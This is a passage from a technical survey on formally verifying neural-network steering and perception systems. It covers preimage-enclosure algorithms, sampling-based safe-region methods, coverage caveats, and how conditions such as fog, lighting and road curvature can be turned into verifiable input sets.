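INVPROP can also use its results to tighten its bounds. Once it finds that dangerous inputs start at 0.6, the input of the second unit, $x - 1$, runs from −0.4 to 1 instead of from −1 to 1. This narrower range gives tighter lines for the next round. In one control problem, repeating these rounds shrank the enclosure's volume by about four orders of magnitude.

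Kotha and colleagues tested the INVPROP algorithm on neural controllers with few inputs. For a controller whose state had two numbers, they looked for all states from which the system would enter an obstacle. INVPROP's enclosure of these states was more than 2,500 times tighter than that of earlier work and took 40 percent as long to compute. For a simulated quadrotor with six state numbers, the enclosure was 257 times tighter. α,β-CROWN now includes the algorithm.

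The enclosure is guaranteed to contain every dangerous input, but it may contain safe inputs too. Without splitting, the enclosure is convex, so it contains every point on a straight line between any two of its points. If a steering network failed on very dark and very bright pictures, a convex enclosure would include many of the ordinary pictures in between. Engineers would have to split the region to exclude those pictures from the enclosure.

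### Boxes that pass a random test

*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) presents ε-ProVe, an algorithm that gives up certainty about each point to run faster. It draws a few thousand random inputs from a box and runs the network on them. It labels the box safe if all the outputs are safe and unsafe if all are unsafe. If the outputs are mixed, it cuts the box in half and tests each half. It stops when the boxes reach a minimum size and leaves any that are still mixed out of the safe set.

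On the worked example, six cuts would give a safe region of [0, 0.594], slightly less than the exact one.

The guarantee comes from a simple calculation. If less than a fraction $R$ of a box is safe, the probability that $n$ independent random inputs are all safe is less than $R^n$. Marzari and colleagues use $R = 0.995$ and $n = 3{,}500$, which gives

$$0.995^{3{,}500} \approx 2.4 \times 10^{-8}$$

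Even with 10,000 boxes, the chance of at least one such mistake is below 0.1 percent. The algorithm therefore guarantees, with 99.9 percent confidence, that at most 0.5 percent of the volume of each returned box is unsafe. The word "provable" in the paper's title refers to this statistical guarantee, not to a proof that every input in a box is safe.

The difference matters when failures are concentrated. Suppose the worked function had a spike above 0.6 that was only 0.0001 wide, somewhere between 0 and 0.5. The spike would fill 0.02 percent of that box, and 3,500 random inputs would all miss it about half the time. When they did, ε-ProVe would label the box safe, and its guarantee would still be true because 0.02 percent is less than 0.5 percent. A sound linear bound could never put the spike inside a safe polytope. For a steering network, the spike might be one particular pattern of shadows,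 and a car that encountered it would capture it in five images a second until the shadows changed.

### How far the methods reach

Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, compared PREMAP and ε-ProVe with a new method of their own, RF-ProVe. It trains many small decision trees on 20,000 random inputs, takes the boxes in which the trees saw only safe examples, and tests each box again with fresh samples. Each cell in the table gives the number of pieces, the coverage of the safe set and the running time:

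| Task | Target | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice | 90% | 15; 90.8%; 12.8 s | 122; 90.5%; 0.65 s | 15; 90.5%; 0.3 s |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 75% | 66; 75.5%; 32 s | 72; 76.5%; 2 s | 22; 76.8%; 4.5 s |
| Landing a spacecraft | 75% | 97; 75.1%; 85 s | 440; 76.5%; 12 s | 42; 75.6%; 59 s |
| Rejoining a formation | 90% | 1,002; 78.7%; 656 s | 4,929; 85.0%; 260 s | 136; 90.1%; 66 s |

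These networks are tiny. The pole-balancing one has 4 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units, and the largest, for the formation task, has two layers of 256 units. The exact method needed 131 pieces and 106 minutes for the aircraft networks and couldn't handle the others.

The sampling methods are faster, but only PREMAP's pieces contain no unsafe inputs. Between 0.02 and 0.5 percent of the volume returned by the two sampling methods was unsafe. Without RF-ProVe's second round of testing, the error on the spacecraft and formation tasks rose to about 3.5 percent.

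ε-ProVe has also handled a robot navigation network with 22 inputs. It found 545 boxes in a minute, which covered 64.7 percent of the region, against an estimated safe share of 67.6 percent.

The safe set is harder to find for images. Zhang and colleagues applied PREMAP to a classifier of handwritten digits with 784 inputs and six layers of 100 units. They let every pixel vary by up to a fixed amount around a given picture, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. With a limit of 0.06, two polytopes covered the whole safe set, up to sampling error, in 3 seconds. With a limit of 0.09, the tool needed 563 polytopes and 6 minutes to cover 75 percent. They also let a square patch in the centre take any values. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels was easy to handle, but for a 4 by 4 patch the tool covered only 43 percent of the safe set after more than 8 minutes.

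Björklund and colleagues extended the method to convolutional networks, the usual type for images, in a version called PREMAP2. They tested it on 32-by-32-pixel pictures of traffic signs, house numbers and everyday objects, with patches of up to 6 by 6 pixels. Within a ten-minute limit, PREMAP2 finished about three times as many of the non-trivial cases as PREMAP. On the control tasks it was at least ten times as fast, but the researchers made both tools split on hidden units, which may not be PREMAP's best setting for some of those tasks. Even the largest patch changes only 108 of the 3,072 numbers in a colour picture, whereas fog changes nearly all of them.

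Another approach replaces the network with a simpler function whose preimage is easy to describe. *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages* (2026) proves that if the new function never differs from the original by more than a known error, its preimage lies between two preimages of the original. In the worked example, with an error of 0.05, an engineer would find the inputs where the new function stays below 0.55. This set must contain [0, 0.5] and lie within [0, 0.6], so it is safe. Keeping the error small everywhere is difficult. The paper relates the error to the distance from any input to the nearest of a set of reference points, and halving that distance takes roughly $2^d$ times as many points in $d$ dimensions.

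### Why counting safe inputs is so hard

Finding a counterexample is NP-hard, as the translation of 3-SAT into a network showed. Measuring the safe set exactly is harder because it amounts to counting solutions instead of finding one, which is a #P-hard problem.

To see why, suppose the network in the same translation treats an input above one half as true and one below it as false, apart from a very thin margin in between. With $n$ inputs, each combination of true and false then fills about $1/2^n$ of the box, so multiplying the exact safe share by $2^n$ reveals how many combinations satisfy all the clauses. A full list of safe regions would also reveal this number, so listing them is at least as hard as counting. Marzari and colleagues add that, unless P equals NP, no fast deterministic algorithm can guarantee the count even to within a constant factor.

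The share is easy to estimate roughly, however. Marzari and colleagues did so for the navigation network in 0.6 seconds, using a million random inputs. Sampling can show that about two-thirds of a region is safe, but not where that part lies, and it will probably find no failures if they fill only a billionth of the region.

The practical obstacle is the number of pieces, which, as in verification, can grow exponentially with the number of inputs if the algorithm splits input ranges, or with the number of uncertain units if it splits on those.

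ε-ProVe's guarantee on coverage also weakens as the number of inputs $d$ grows. If the safe set consists of boxes at least $k$ times as wide as the smallest box the algorithm can use, the algorithm finds at least this share of it:

$$\left(\frac{k-2}{k}\right)^d$$

For $k = 10$, the guaranteed share is 64 percent with two inputs, 17 percent with eight and 0.7 percent with twenty-two. Actual coverage can be much better, as it was for the navigation network. But for the lane-keeping network's 7,056 inputs, guaranteeing 90 percent would require a $k$ of about 134,000, far more than the 256 levels of brightness a camera distinguishes.

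### Does the share of volume mean anything for driving?

A manufacturer might report that its steering network is provably safe on 99 percent of an input region. This figure is not a success rate on real images, because it counts every possible input in the region equally and real images fill almost none of the space. A million cars that each recorded five images a second for a century would collect about $10^{16}$ images, out of some $10^{16{,}992}$ possible inputs. All of those images could fall in the 1 percent not proven safe, and a region covering only a billionth of the space might contain them all.

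When there are many dimensions, small changes in a box's width also cause enormous changes in its volume. If a verified box is 1 percent narrower than the target box along each of 7,056 dimensions, it contains only about $10^{-31}$ of the target's volume. Coverage measured by volume is then practically zero, even though the proof covers 99 percent of the target variation in every pixel. In the experiment with handwritten digits, increasing the variation from 0.06 to 0.07 multiplied the volume by about $10^{52}$.

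A coverage of nearly 100 percent can be just as misleading. The box around one highway picture holds about $10^{3{,}366}$ images if each pixel value may change by one level. A proof for 99.99 percent of them would leave out about $10^{3{,}362}$. Zhang and colleagues compared PREMAP with α,β-CROWN on a digit whose pixels could vary by 0.04. α,β-CROWN couldn't determine whether the region was safe, while PREMAP's polytopes covered all of it up to sampling error. That is more informative than "unknown", but it doesn't rule out a counterexample in a part that the samples missed.

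Marzari and colleagues consider image data less meaningful for safety analysis and chose tasks whose inputs are physical quantities. That choice is reasonable for testing an algorithm, but a lane-keeping network has to work with images.

#### Weighting inputs by likelihood

One answer is to count likely inputs more heavily. PREMAP2 lets its user assign a weight $w(x)$ to each input and measures the proved region's share of the total weight instead of its share of the volume. Suppose inputs from 0 to 0.5 in the worked example are nine times as likely as those in equally long stretches elsewhere, so they get weight 9 and the rest get weight 1. The total weight is $9 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 1.5 = 6$. The proved region [0, 0.5] has 4.5 of this, so its share rises from 25 to 75 percent with no change to the proof.

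The weights have to come from somewhere, and nobody has a formula for the likelihood of a camera image. Even with such a formula, random inputs would nearly all look like static and have a weight close to zero. Björklund and colleagues check for this problem with the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w(x)\right)^2}{\sum w(x)^2}$$

If 20 of 2,000 samples have equal weight and the others have none, the effective sample size is 20. One suggested warning sign is an effective size well below 1 percent of the real sample size. For road images, a manufacturer could instead take a new set of recorded images and count how many lie inside the verified region. That count would give an ordinary statistical estimate of the region's coverage, while safety inside the region would rest on the proof.

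Weighting by frequency also has the same problem as average risk, because a region could cover 99 percent of likely images and exclude every foggy one. PREMAP2's weights don't have to follow frequency, and Björklund and colleagues suggest using them to prioritize specific dangerous conditions. Reporting coverage separately for each condition in the ODD would be even clearer.

#### Working in few dimensions

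The other approach is to search a space with few dimensions, where most points represent something that could happen. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) did this for systems with two to six state variables. One was a one-tenth-scale car, described by its sideways error, its heading error and the free space on either side. They trained a small network to mark the states from which a backup controller could keep the car safe. An enumeration method similar to RF-ProVe found boxes of states where the network was wrong, and these became new training examples. A separate exact verifier then proved the final result, so the proof didn't depend on sampling.

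For the car, the certified region contained 62 percent of the states that were safe in simulation. An earlier training method, which looked for individual counterexamples, failed to produce a certificate within 150 minutes. On the pole-balancing task, the new method was faster but certified a slightly smaller region, because boxes fit a curved boundary badly. The 62 percent figure is easy to interpret because the car's state has only four dimensions, and a random point in that space is a plausible state for a car. But the proof assumes the four numbers are correct and doesn't cover the sensors that measure them.

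A steering network that receives images also needs a description of those images in a few numbers, such as the density of fog. Even then, the share of the range that is proven safe depends on the scale. Suppose that visibility can range from 150 to 1,000 metres and that the network is provably safe from 300 metres upwards. Measured by visibility, the proof covers 82 percent of the range. Fog density is proportional to one divided by the visibility, so measured by density the same proof covers only 41 percent. The boundary at 300 metres is the same on both scales, and a manufacturer could write it into an ODD.

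## How can fog, darkness or a road type be turned into a set of inputs?

Formal verification requires an input region, but an ODD gives only the name of a condition and a limit, such as fog with at least 150 metres of visibility. Someone has to decide which lists of numbers count as pictures of that fog. Researchers call this the specification problem. If the chosen set is wrong, even a correct proof does not show how the network behaves in fog.

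### Why a box around a picture doesn't work

Most verification research lets every pixel of a picture vary by a small fixed amount. *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) shows that a network's tolerance of such changes can be a poor guide to its tolerance of haze. The paper tested two small networks that read speed-limit signs, to find the smallest pixel change and the smallest amount of haze that would cause a mistake. Both pixel values and haze ran from 0 to 1, with a haze of 1 meaning a blank picture. On one sign, network A could fail after pixel changes of 0.002 but withstood haze up to 0.623, while network B withstood pixel changes up to 0.006 but failed at a haze of 0.525. An engineer who chose between them by pixel changes on that sign would pick network B, which tolerates less haze.

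The boxes are also far too small to contain a hazy picture. If a dark pixel has the value 0.1 and the haze has the value 0.9, haze at a strength of 0.5 raises the pixel to 0.5. That change of 0.4 is 200 times the 0.002 that the boxes allow.

Larger boxes have the opposite fault because they contain mixtures that no camera could record, as the example of day and night showed. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) report in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* that when every pixel may take any value, verification always produces counterexamples that experts reject as unrealistic, such as pictures without texture.

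A better approach describes the condition with a few numbers $p$, such as the density of fog, and a function $g$ that turns them into a picture. The input set and the claim to prove are then

$$X_P = \{\, g(p) : p \in P \,\}, \qquad f(g(p)) \in Y \quad \text{for every } p \in P$$

If $g$ uses only operations that the verifier supports, engineers can put it in front of the network $f$ as extra layers. The verifier then analyzes one longer network with a few inputs instead of 7,056. The usefulness of the result depends on whether $g$ produces the pictures that a camera would record.

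### Brightness, contrast and rotation

For brightness and contrast, $g$ is a short formula. It multiplies each pixel $x$ of a recorded picture by a contrast factor, adds a brightness shift, and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1:

$$g(x, b, c) = \min\bigl(\max((1+c)\,x + b,\ 0),\ 1\bigr)$$

The cut-off is the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(y) - \mathrm{ReLU}(y-1)$ from the worked example on verification, so two ReLU units per pixel reproduce it exactly.

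Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, built such layers for brightness, contrast, hue, saturation, lightness and rotation. For a network that classified traffic signs, converting a change in lightness into a plain pixel box let them prove the classification stable for changes up to 0.0025 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the formula as an extra layer raised the limit to 0.134, and cutting the range into pieces raised it to 0.332. A search over a grid of lightness values found failures at 0.365 on average, so the proof covered about nine-tenths of the range in which the search had found no failure.

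Rotation is harder because each original pixel affects a given position only briefly as the picture turns, so straight lines fit the relationship badly. On the traffic-sign network, the proof without any splitting covered 0.04 degrees. Dividing the range into half-degree intervals, and each of those into 100 parts, extended the proof to 31.5 degrees, while the grid search found failures at 33.4 degrees. So many pieces are needed because, as Mohapatra and colleagues prove, one pass of linear bounds that covers a set of pictures also covers every weighted average of them. Averaging a sign tilted left with the same sign tilted right produces a double exposure, which the network may not classify correctly.

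Whole-pixel shifts of the picture don't need such a proof, because there are finitely many of them and a computer can try each one. The earlier *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) analysed twelve transformations, including blurring and geometric changes, and showed that the time to check them grows only polynomially with picture size.

These proofs assume that the formula describes the real change, which is doubtful for darkness, since headlights brighten part of the scene while the rest dims. The formula also has no unit that an ODD could use, because the camera adjusts its exposure as the light fades, so a brightness shift of −0.2 doesn't correspond to a particular number of lux. *Lost in Fog* (2026), which tests driving models rather than formally verifying them, multiplies brightness by 0.4 or 1.6 to imitate tunnel entrances and sun glare. This seems reasonable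 for a sudden error in exposure, but real glare washes out one part of the picture more than the rest.

### Fog from a physical formula

Paterson and colleagues model haze as a blend of each pixel with a haze colour $C$:

$$x' = (1-\varepsilon)\,x + \varepsilon\, C$$

For a fixed picture, this is a straight line in $\varepsilon$, so the exact verifier Marabou can include it without approximation. Paterson and colleagues ran the verifier on 30 pictures with each of the two small networks, and the proved limit always matched the limit they had found by testing.

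Their results also show why the property needs as much thought as the input set. One class of speed sign seemed almost immune to haze because two of the networks assigned that class to a picture of nothing but haze.

A road sign is small and all at one distance, so a single value of $\varepsilon$ is a fair description of the fog in front of it. If $d$ is the distance to the sign and $V$ is the visibility, then

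$$\varepsilon = 1 - 0.05^{\,d/V}$$

For a sign 50 metres away, the ODD's minimum visibility of 150 metres gives $\varepsilon = 0.63$. Network A, which failed at 0.623, would misread its sign when visibility dropped to about 154 metres, which is just inside the ODD.

A view of a whole road needs a separate distance for each pixel. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) uses the standard optical model, in which pixel $i$ has brightness $J_i$ in clear air and lies at distance $d_i$, the fog itself has brightness $A$, and $\beta$ measures how dense it is:

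$$I_i = J_i\, e^{-\beta d_i} + A\,(1 - e^{-\beta d_i}), \qquad V = \frac{2.996}{\beta}$$

The ODD's fog limit of 150 metres becomes $\beta \le 0.02$ per metre. Suppose two patches of road, 20 and 60 metres away, both have clear-air brightness 0.2, and the fog has $A = 0.8$. As $\beta$ rises from 0 to 0.02, the near patch brightens to 0.40 and the far patch to 0.62. A pixel box would also allow a foggy near patch with a clear far patch, which the formula excludes because the same $\beta$ applies to both.

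The exponential is curved, so a verifier has to enclose it between straight lines. At 60 metres and $\beta = 0.01$, the fog lets through 0.55 of the light, but a line between the ends of the range gives 0.65. Cutting the range of $\beta$ into ten pieces reduces this error to less than 0.002, and ten pieces in one dimension take little computation. Fog is therefore mathematically one of the easiest conditions to turn into an input set.

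The formula may not match real fog. It assumes that the fog is even and its brightness constant, and the 2017 paper notes that constant brightness generally holds only by day. But the lane-keeping ODD also permits driving under street lamps, each of which lights up the fog around it. The formula also needs correct distances. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, point out that fog simulators that rely on laser measurements often leave distant regions entirely clear, because the laser doesn't reach them. Other simulators tint the fog blue or green. Mohamed and Huang estimate distances from the picture itself and base the fog's colour on more than 2,000 real foggy pictures.

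People preferred this synthetic fog to that of an established simulator in 93 percent of 440 comparisons. However, object detectors trained on it and then fine-tuned on real fog at the standard learning rate did worse than detectors trained on real fog alone. With a learning rate ten times higher, they did slightly better. Human preference is therefore weak evidence that a network would react to synthetic fog as it does to real fog.

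*A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) warns that values of $\beta$ aren't comparable between studies, because they measure distance differently. Studies that measure it in metres use values up to 0.02, while one that estimates relative distance from single pictures uses 2 to 4. *Lost in Fog* equates a coefficient of 0.3 with about 500 metres of visibility and 0.7 with about 100 metres. Under the formula above, visibility is inversely proportional to the coefficient, so 0.7 should correspond to about 214 metres. This discrepancy hardly matters for a rough stress test, but a proof that used such a scale could misplace the boundary of the safe region by a factor of two. Ghalan and colleagues considered a fog formula for their steering networks but rejected it in favour of blending pairs of simulator pictures.

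### Rendering a scene from every viewpoint

A formula that alters a recorded picture leaves the camera position unchanged, so $g$ must render the scene anew to cover a range of positions. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) does this for scenes made of Gaussian splats, which are soft, coloured blobs that software fits to ordinary photographs. It computes a lower and an upper limit on every pixel that together enclose every picture the camera could take of the scene from a continuous range of positions.

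The limits are loose when the camera's movement changes which blob is in front of which, because the method then has to allow for several orders at once. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) similarly finds that bounds on transformed pictures are often too loose to be informative. Such a proof also covers only the stretch of road that someone photographed. A manufacturer could use it for a parking facility or a fixed shuttle route, but not for a whole road type such as "all dual carriageways".

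### Generators that learn the pictures

Nobody has a formula for everything that varies on a road, so an alternative is to train a neural network to be $g$. The network learns from many pictures to produce similar ones from a few numbers, called latent variables. *Generate and Verify* (2020) trained a network that turns the configuration of a scene into a picture, then verified a perception network on a region of configurations. The paper acknowledges that this makes part of the analysis empirical, because the generator is learned from data.

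#### The 2025 study of latent polytopes

Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) applied the idea to steering in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*. In the driving simulator CARLA, an autopilot drove a car around a custom track while software recorded the front camera's pictures and the steering commands. They reduced each picture to 80 by 64 greyscale pixels, or 5,120 numbers, and trained two steering networks, NvidiaNet and the larger ResNet18.

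They also trained a variational autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that compresses a picture into eight latent variables and a decoder that rebuilds the picture from them. The verification then took four steps:

1. Group the pictures by steering command, for example all those with a command between 0.1 and 0.4.
2. Encode each group and draw the smallest polytope around its sampled points in the eight-dimensional space, leaving out points far from the group's average.
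3. Connect the decoder to the steering network, so that eight numbers go in and a steering command comes out.
4. Ask α,β-CROWN to prove that every point in the polytope leads to a command in the right range.

Two of the five properties concerned safety and required the network never to steer left on the right-turn polytope, or right on the left-turn one. The other three required the command to stay between −0.4 and −0.1, between −0.1 and 0.1, or between 0.1 and 0.4. Parameshwaran and Wang then repeated the process with pictures of altered brightness or with motion blur, retraining the autoencoder each time. The table counts the properties that the tool proved:

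| Pictures | NvidiaNet | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Brightness 80–120% | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Brightness 60–140% | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Brightness 50–150% | not reported | 3 of 5 |
| Blur over 1–2 pixels | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Blur over 3–4 pixels | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Blur over 5–6 pixels | not reported | 5 of 5 |

Nearly every proof took less than a second on one graphics card, and the slowest took 1.8 seconds. Proving the two safety properties directly on the brightness-altered pictures took 3 to 5 seconds, about seven to eleven times as long.

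The speed is impressive, but the proofs assume that a real picture and the autoencoder's reconstruction of it lead to nearly the same steering command. Parameshwaran and Wang aim for a difference of about 1 percent, which they can measure on recorded pictures but don't prove for others. Their polytopes also leave out much of what the autoencoder has learned, because they include only points within two standard deviations of a group's average. If the points follow a round bell curve in eight dimensions, about 14 percent of them are that close when the limit applies to the overall distance, and 69 percent when it applies to each variable separately.

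A more serious problem for an ODD is that each polytope represents a range of steering commands rather than a road condition. The formal definition groups pictures by the output of the network under test. If that network wrongly steered left on a right-hand bend, the picture would join the left-turn group and could never count as a failure. Grouping by the autopilot's command, which the paper also describes, would avoid this. With either grouping, the latent variables have no units, so a proof for pictures with 60 to 140 percent brightness doesn't show which points in the polytope are dark.

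#### Giving the generator physical inputs

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses an image generator whose inputs have physical units. The generator produces the images a car's camera would record as the car approaches an obstacle. It takes the car's state, which fixes the geometry of the scene, and the sun's altitude, from 0 to 90 degrees, which changes the scene's appearance. A box of inputs can therefore describe a condition such as "the sun is between 10 and 30 degrees above the horizon".

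Akinwande and colleagues trained the generator in about 30 seconds on pictures from 150 simulated drives, then tested it on 50 other drives. Its 32-by-32-pixel pictures scored 0.82 on a common measure of structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. An earlier generator with about 130 times as many parameters scored 0.49, and its random inputs had no physical meaning. Using the new generator in place of the camera, they proved safe braking for 47 percent of the combinations of starting distance and speed and found failures in another 35 percent. This took 550 hours of computing on graphics processors.

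The range of sun altitudes stops at the horizon, so it does not include night. The generator can barely show how shadows move, because the sun's altitude only rescales and shifts whole layers of the picture. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee links their generator to the camera it replaces, and that they have trained and tested it only on simulated pictures.

No simple equation relates rainfall in millimetres per hour to pixel values. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) applied "rainy" and "foggy" filters at three strengths to 500 driving pictures and checked whether the steering decision provably stayed the same. Fog was harder to certify than rain, probably because it hides the lane markings. Applying this method to an ODD that permits light rain below 2.5 mm an hour would require measuring how filter strength relates to rainfall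 rate.

### A second network that recognises the condition

Some conditions are easier to recognise than to generate. A person can easily tell whether a road bends sharply to the right, but would struggle to write down or draw every such road. In 2019, Cheng and colleagues used this difference to examine an Audi network that takes camera images and outputs the next point the car should head for.

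They trained a second, small network on pictures that people had labelled, so that it answers "yes" when the road bends right. This recogniser doesn't read the pixels. It takes its input from a late layer of Audi's network, after most of the processing. If $n$ is the list of values in that layer, $h$ the recogniser, $r$ the rest of Audi's network and $R$ the set of dangerous outputs, the verifier has to show that

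$$\text{no } n \in S \text{ has both } h(n) = 1 \text{ and } r(n) \in R$$

The question now includes the condition, so nobody has to describe the pictures. In the terms of the previous section, the input region is the preimage of the answer "yes". The verifier also skips all the earlier layers, so it is possible to study a network far too large to verify as a whole.

The set $S$ limits which values the layer may take. Allowing every possible value would again let in meaningless inputs, so Cheng and colleagues recorded the lowest and highest value each unit took on training pictures from a stretch of the German A9 motorway. These ranges were often too loose, so in some cases they also limited the difference between neighbouring units. A runtime monitor has to check that the values stay within these limits while the car is driving, because the proof doesn't apply outside them.

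They used this method to prove that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight on, which is a much more likely mistake. They suspect that this proof failed because of the network itself.

Their proof assumes that the recogniser is right about every picture, including new ones. Where it isn't, they replace certainty with a probability of $1 - \gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the chance that a picture shows a right-hand bend and the recogniser misses it. This figure can mislead when such bends are rare. If 2 percent of pictures show one and the recogniser misses a quarter of them, $\gamma$ is only 0.5 percent, so the guarantee is 99.5 percent even though a quarter of the bends lie outside the proof. For an ODD, the share of missed bends is more useful.

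Some conditions can't be recognised from a network's last layers. When Cheng and colleagues trained a recogniser for traffic in the neighbouring lanes, it did little better than chance. A network that only has to follow the road tends to discard information about other cars before its last layers. A recogniser that reads an earlier layer, or the pixels themselves, could still detect those cars, but the verifier would then have to analyse most of the network.

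Later researchers have extended the idea to properties that contain other trained networks, and tools have begun to support such properties. According to Ladner and colleagues, version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB format accepts several networks and nonlinear operations in one query, so an engineer can state a property about a recogniser or generator without first merging that network with the one under test. The guarantee can still only be as good as the network used in the specification, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes in discussing generators.

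### Putting a limit on the error

If engineers knew how far a generated picture can differ from the real one, they could include the difference in the proof. The input set would become

$$X_{P,\delta} = \{\, g(p) + e : p \in P,\ |e_i| \le \delta \text{ for every pixel } i \,\}$$

which surrounds each generated picture with a small pixel box. If every real picture of the condition lies within $\delta$ of some generated one, a proof for this set covers them all.

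At present the necessary $\delta$ is usually too large. The driving images from Akinwande and colleagues' generator differ from the simulator's by a root mean square of 0.118 per pixel, so the largest errors must be at least that big. The pixel boxes in the verification competition typically allow changes of 2/255 to 8/255, or about 0.008 to 0.031. A box that covers the generator's error would have to be at least 3.7 times as wide as the widest of these.

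#### A limit from the sensor

The error is much smaller when $g$ models a single physical effect. *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) gives the best example, an aircraft system for detecting wildfires, studied with its manufacturer, Elbit Systems. From far away a new fire is almost a point, and the lens spreads its light over 5 by 5 pixels in a pattern that depends on the fire's exact position and on small differences between lenses. The sensor's manufacturer supplied a model of this blur and confirmed in the laboratory that the model's error was negligible compared with the sensor's noise.

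Verifiers couldn't handle the manufacturer's model, so Refaeli and colleagues trained a small network to imitate it, with four inputs for position, blur and intensity. The network's errors on both training and validation data were below the sensor's noise floor. They connected the network to the detector and checked whether any permitted combination of inputs could make the detector miss the fire. For 2,011 background pictures, α,β-CROWN proved detection in 548 cases, found a counterexample in 212 and ran out of time after four hours in 1,251. They also tested a simpler property, that a brighter fire should never reduce the detector's confidence. The tool settled every case in under five minutes per picture, with 1,134 proofs and 877 counterexamples.

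The comparison with noise gives the error a physical scale, which the driving studies lack, but it leaves two gaps. First, the researchers measured the imitation's error on samples, not over the whole range of inputs, and they list its verification as future work. Second, an error below the noise floor is harmless only if the detector tolerates noise of that size, which the queries don't test because they contain no noise. Adding a box with $\delta$ equal to the noise floor would close the second gap but cause more time-outs.

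#### A limit from statistics

A statistical method called conformal inference needs no physical model. Suppose engineers compare 999 real pictures with their generated counterparts and record the largest error. If the next picture comes from the same source as the others, the chance that its error is no larger is at least 999 in 1,000. *QuantileGS* (2026) applies this kind of bound to the colour errors of Gaussian-splat pictures. The statistical mode of NNV3 is similar, but it approximates the network under test instead of the pictures. Tumlin and colleagues train a simpler model of that network and use a separate set of samples to bound the difference between the two.

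The condition that pictures come "from the same source" is hard to meet. A car that records 999 pictures during one foggy drive has sampled only one instance of fog. If all the calibration drives took place on dry roads, the bound would not apply to pictures of wet roads, which are exactly the ones a generator trained on dry roads would leave out.

*Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) uses another statistical criterion. A classifier passes if, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, it classifies a picture from the generator correctly even after any small pixel change. $\delta$ is the permitted share of failures, not the size of the pixel change. This criterion measures how often the classifier fails on generated pictures, but not how many real pictures the generator can't produce.

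### Which ODD attributes can be expressed today?

| ODD attribute | Input set available? | Method | What the proof has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illumination | Partly | Brightness and contrast formula, or a generator with the sun's altitude as an input | The formula matches real changes in light; the existing generator covers only a sun above the horizon |
| Fog | Yes, by day, for recorded scenes | Fog equation with a distance for each pixel | Fog is even and the distances are right |
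| Rain | Only roughly | Rain filter or trained generator | The filter's strength matches a rainfall rate, and its pictures include spray, reflections and drops on the lens |
| Road curvature | Indirectly | Recogniser for bends, or a generator with curvature as an input | The recogniser misses no bends, or the generator draws every kind of bend |
| Road type | Indirectly | Recogniser trained on labelled pictures | The type is visible, which a road's legal class may not be |
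| Road users | Only in narrow cases | Generator with the distance to one known obstacle | Other road users look and behave like those in the training data |
| Geofence | No | Map and positioning system, outside the network | The position and the map are correct |

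## Does a proof about single images show how the car will drive?

Even if an engineer has the right set of foggy pictures and a proof that fog never changes the steering by more than one degree on any of them, the car could still leave its lane. At 20 mph, a one-degree error moves a typical car sideways by about a centimetre in a fifth of a second, and by more than 90 centimetres in two seconds. The proof covers each picture separately, so it does not limit how long an error can last.

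On the road, the network works in a closed loop, where each command moves the car and the car's new position determines the next picture. Small errors can therefore cancel out or build up. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) points out that finding the failures of a vision system in isolation doesn't show whether the whole vehicle is safe. Ghalan and colleagues tried to connect network errors to vehicle safety by working out how large a lasting steering error a car can tolerate. They also drove every network in a simulator, so readers can compare their proofs with how the simulated cars drove.

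### Two roads and four networks

In the study, the car drove at a constant 20 mph on two roads in the CARLA simulator, with a front camera as its only sensor. One road is a highway loop, which the car drove in both directions. The other is a 2.3-kilometre lap of an urban arterial road, excluding its two intersections. The arterial has more straight road than the highway but tighter bends, with a minimum radius of 22 to 27 metres, compared with 45 to 63 metres on the highway.

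For each road, Ghalan and colleagues trained one small network on clear pictures only and another on a mixture of clear weather, fog, night and low sun. Both learned from a larger teacher network, which was trained first. The teacher drove the route, and whenever it strayed, a conventional controller supplied the correct steering for the next round of training. The two highway networks have 5,152 and 15,456 ReLU units. The two arterial networks have 50,944 and 101,888 because they needed a larger picture to stay in their lane.

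To describe a condition, the researchers took two simulator pictures from exactly the same position $p$, one clear and one with the condition at full strength, and blended them:

$$x_p(s) = x_p^{\text{clear}} + s\,\bigl(x_p^{\text{cond}} - x_p^{\text{clear}}\bigr), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

The verifier then has to cover only the range of the strength $s$.

The first attempt used the standard fog equation. It accounted for about 85 percent of the variation in the road part of CARLA's foggy pictures, but the network reacted far more strongly to the equation's fog than to the simulator's. Formulas for night failed in the same way. Photographs of real roads were unsuitable because the clear and foggy ones came from separate drives and so also differed in viewpoint. Rain could not be modeled this way because CARLA draws it partly at random, and two pictures can't define a range of random patterns.

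### How much steering error can the car tolerate?

The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car, with its mirrors, is 2.164 metres wide. A centred car therefore has room on each side of

$$\frac{3.5 - 2.164}{2} = 0.668 \text{ metres}$$

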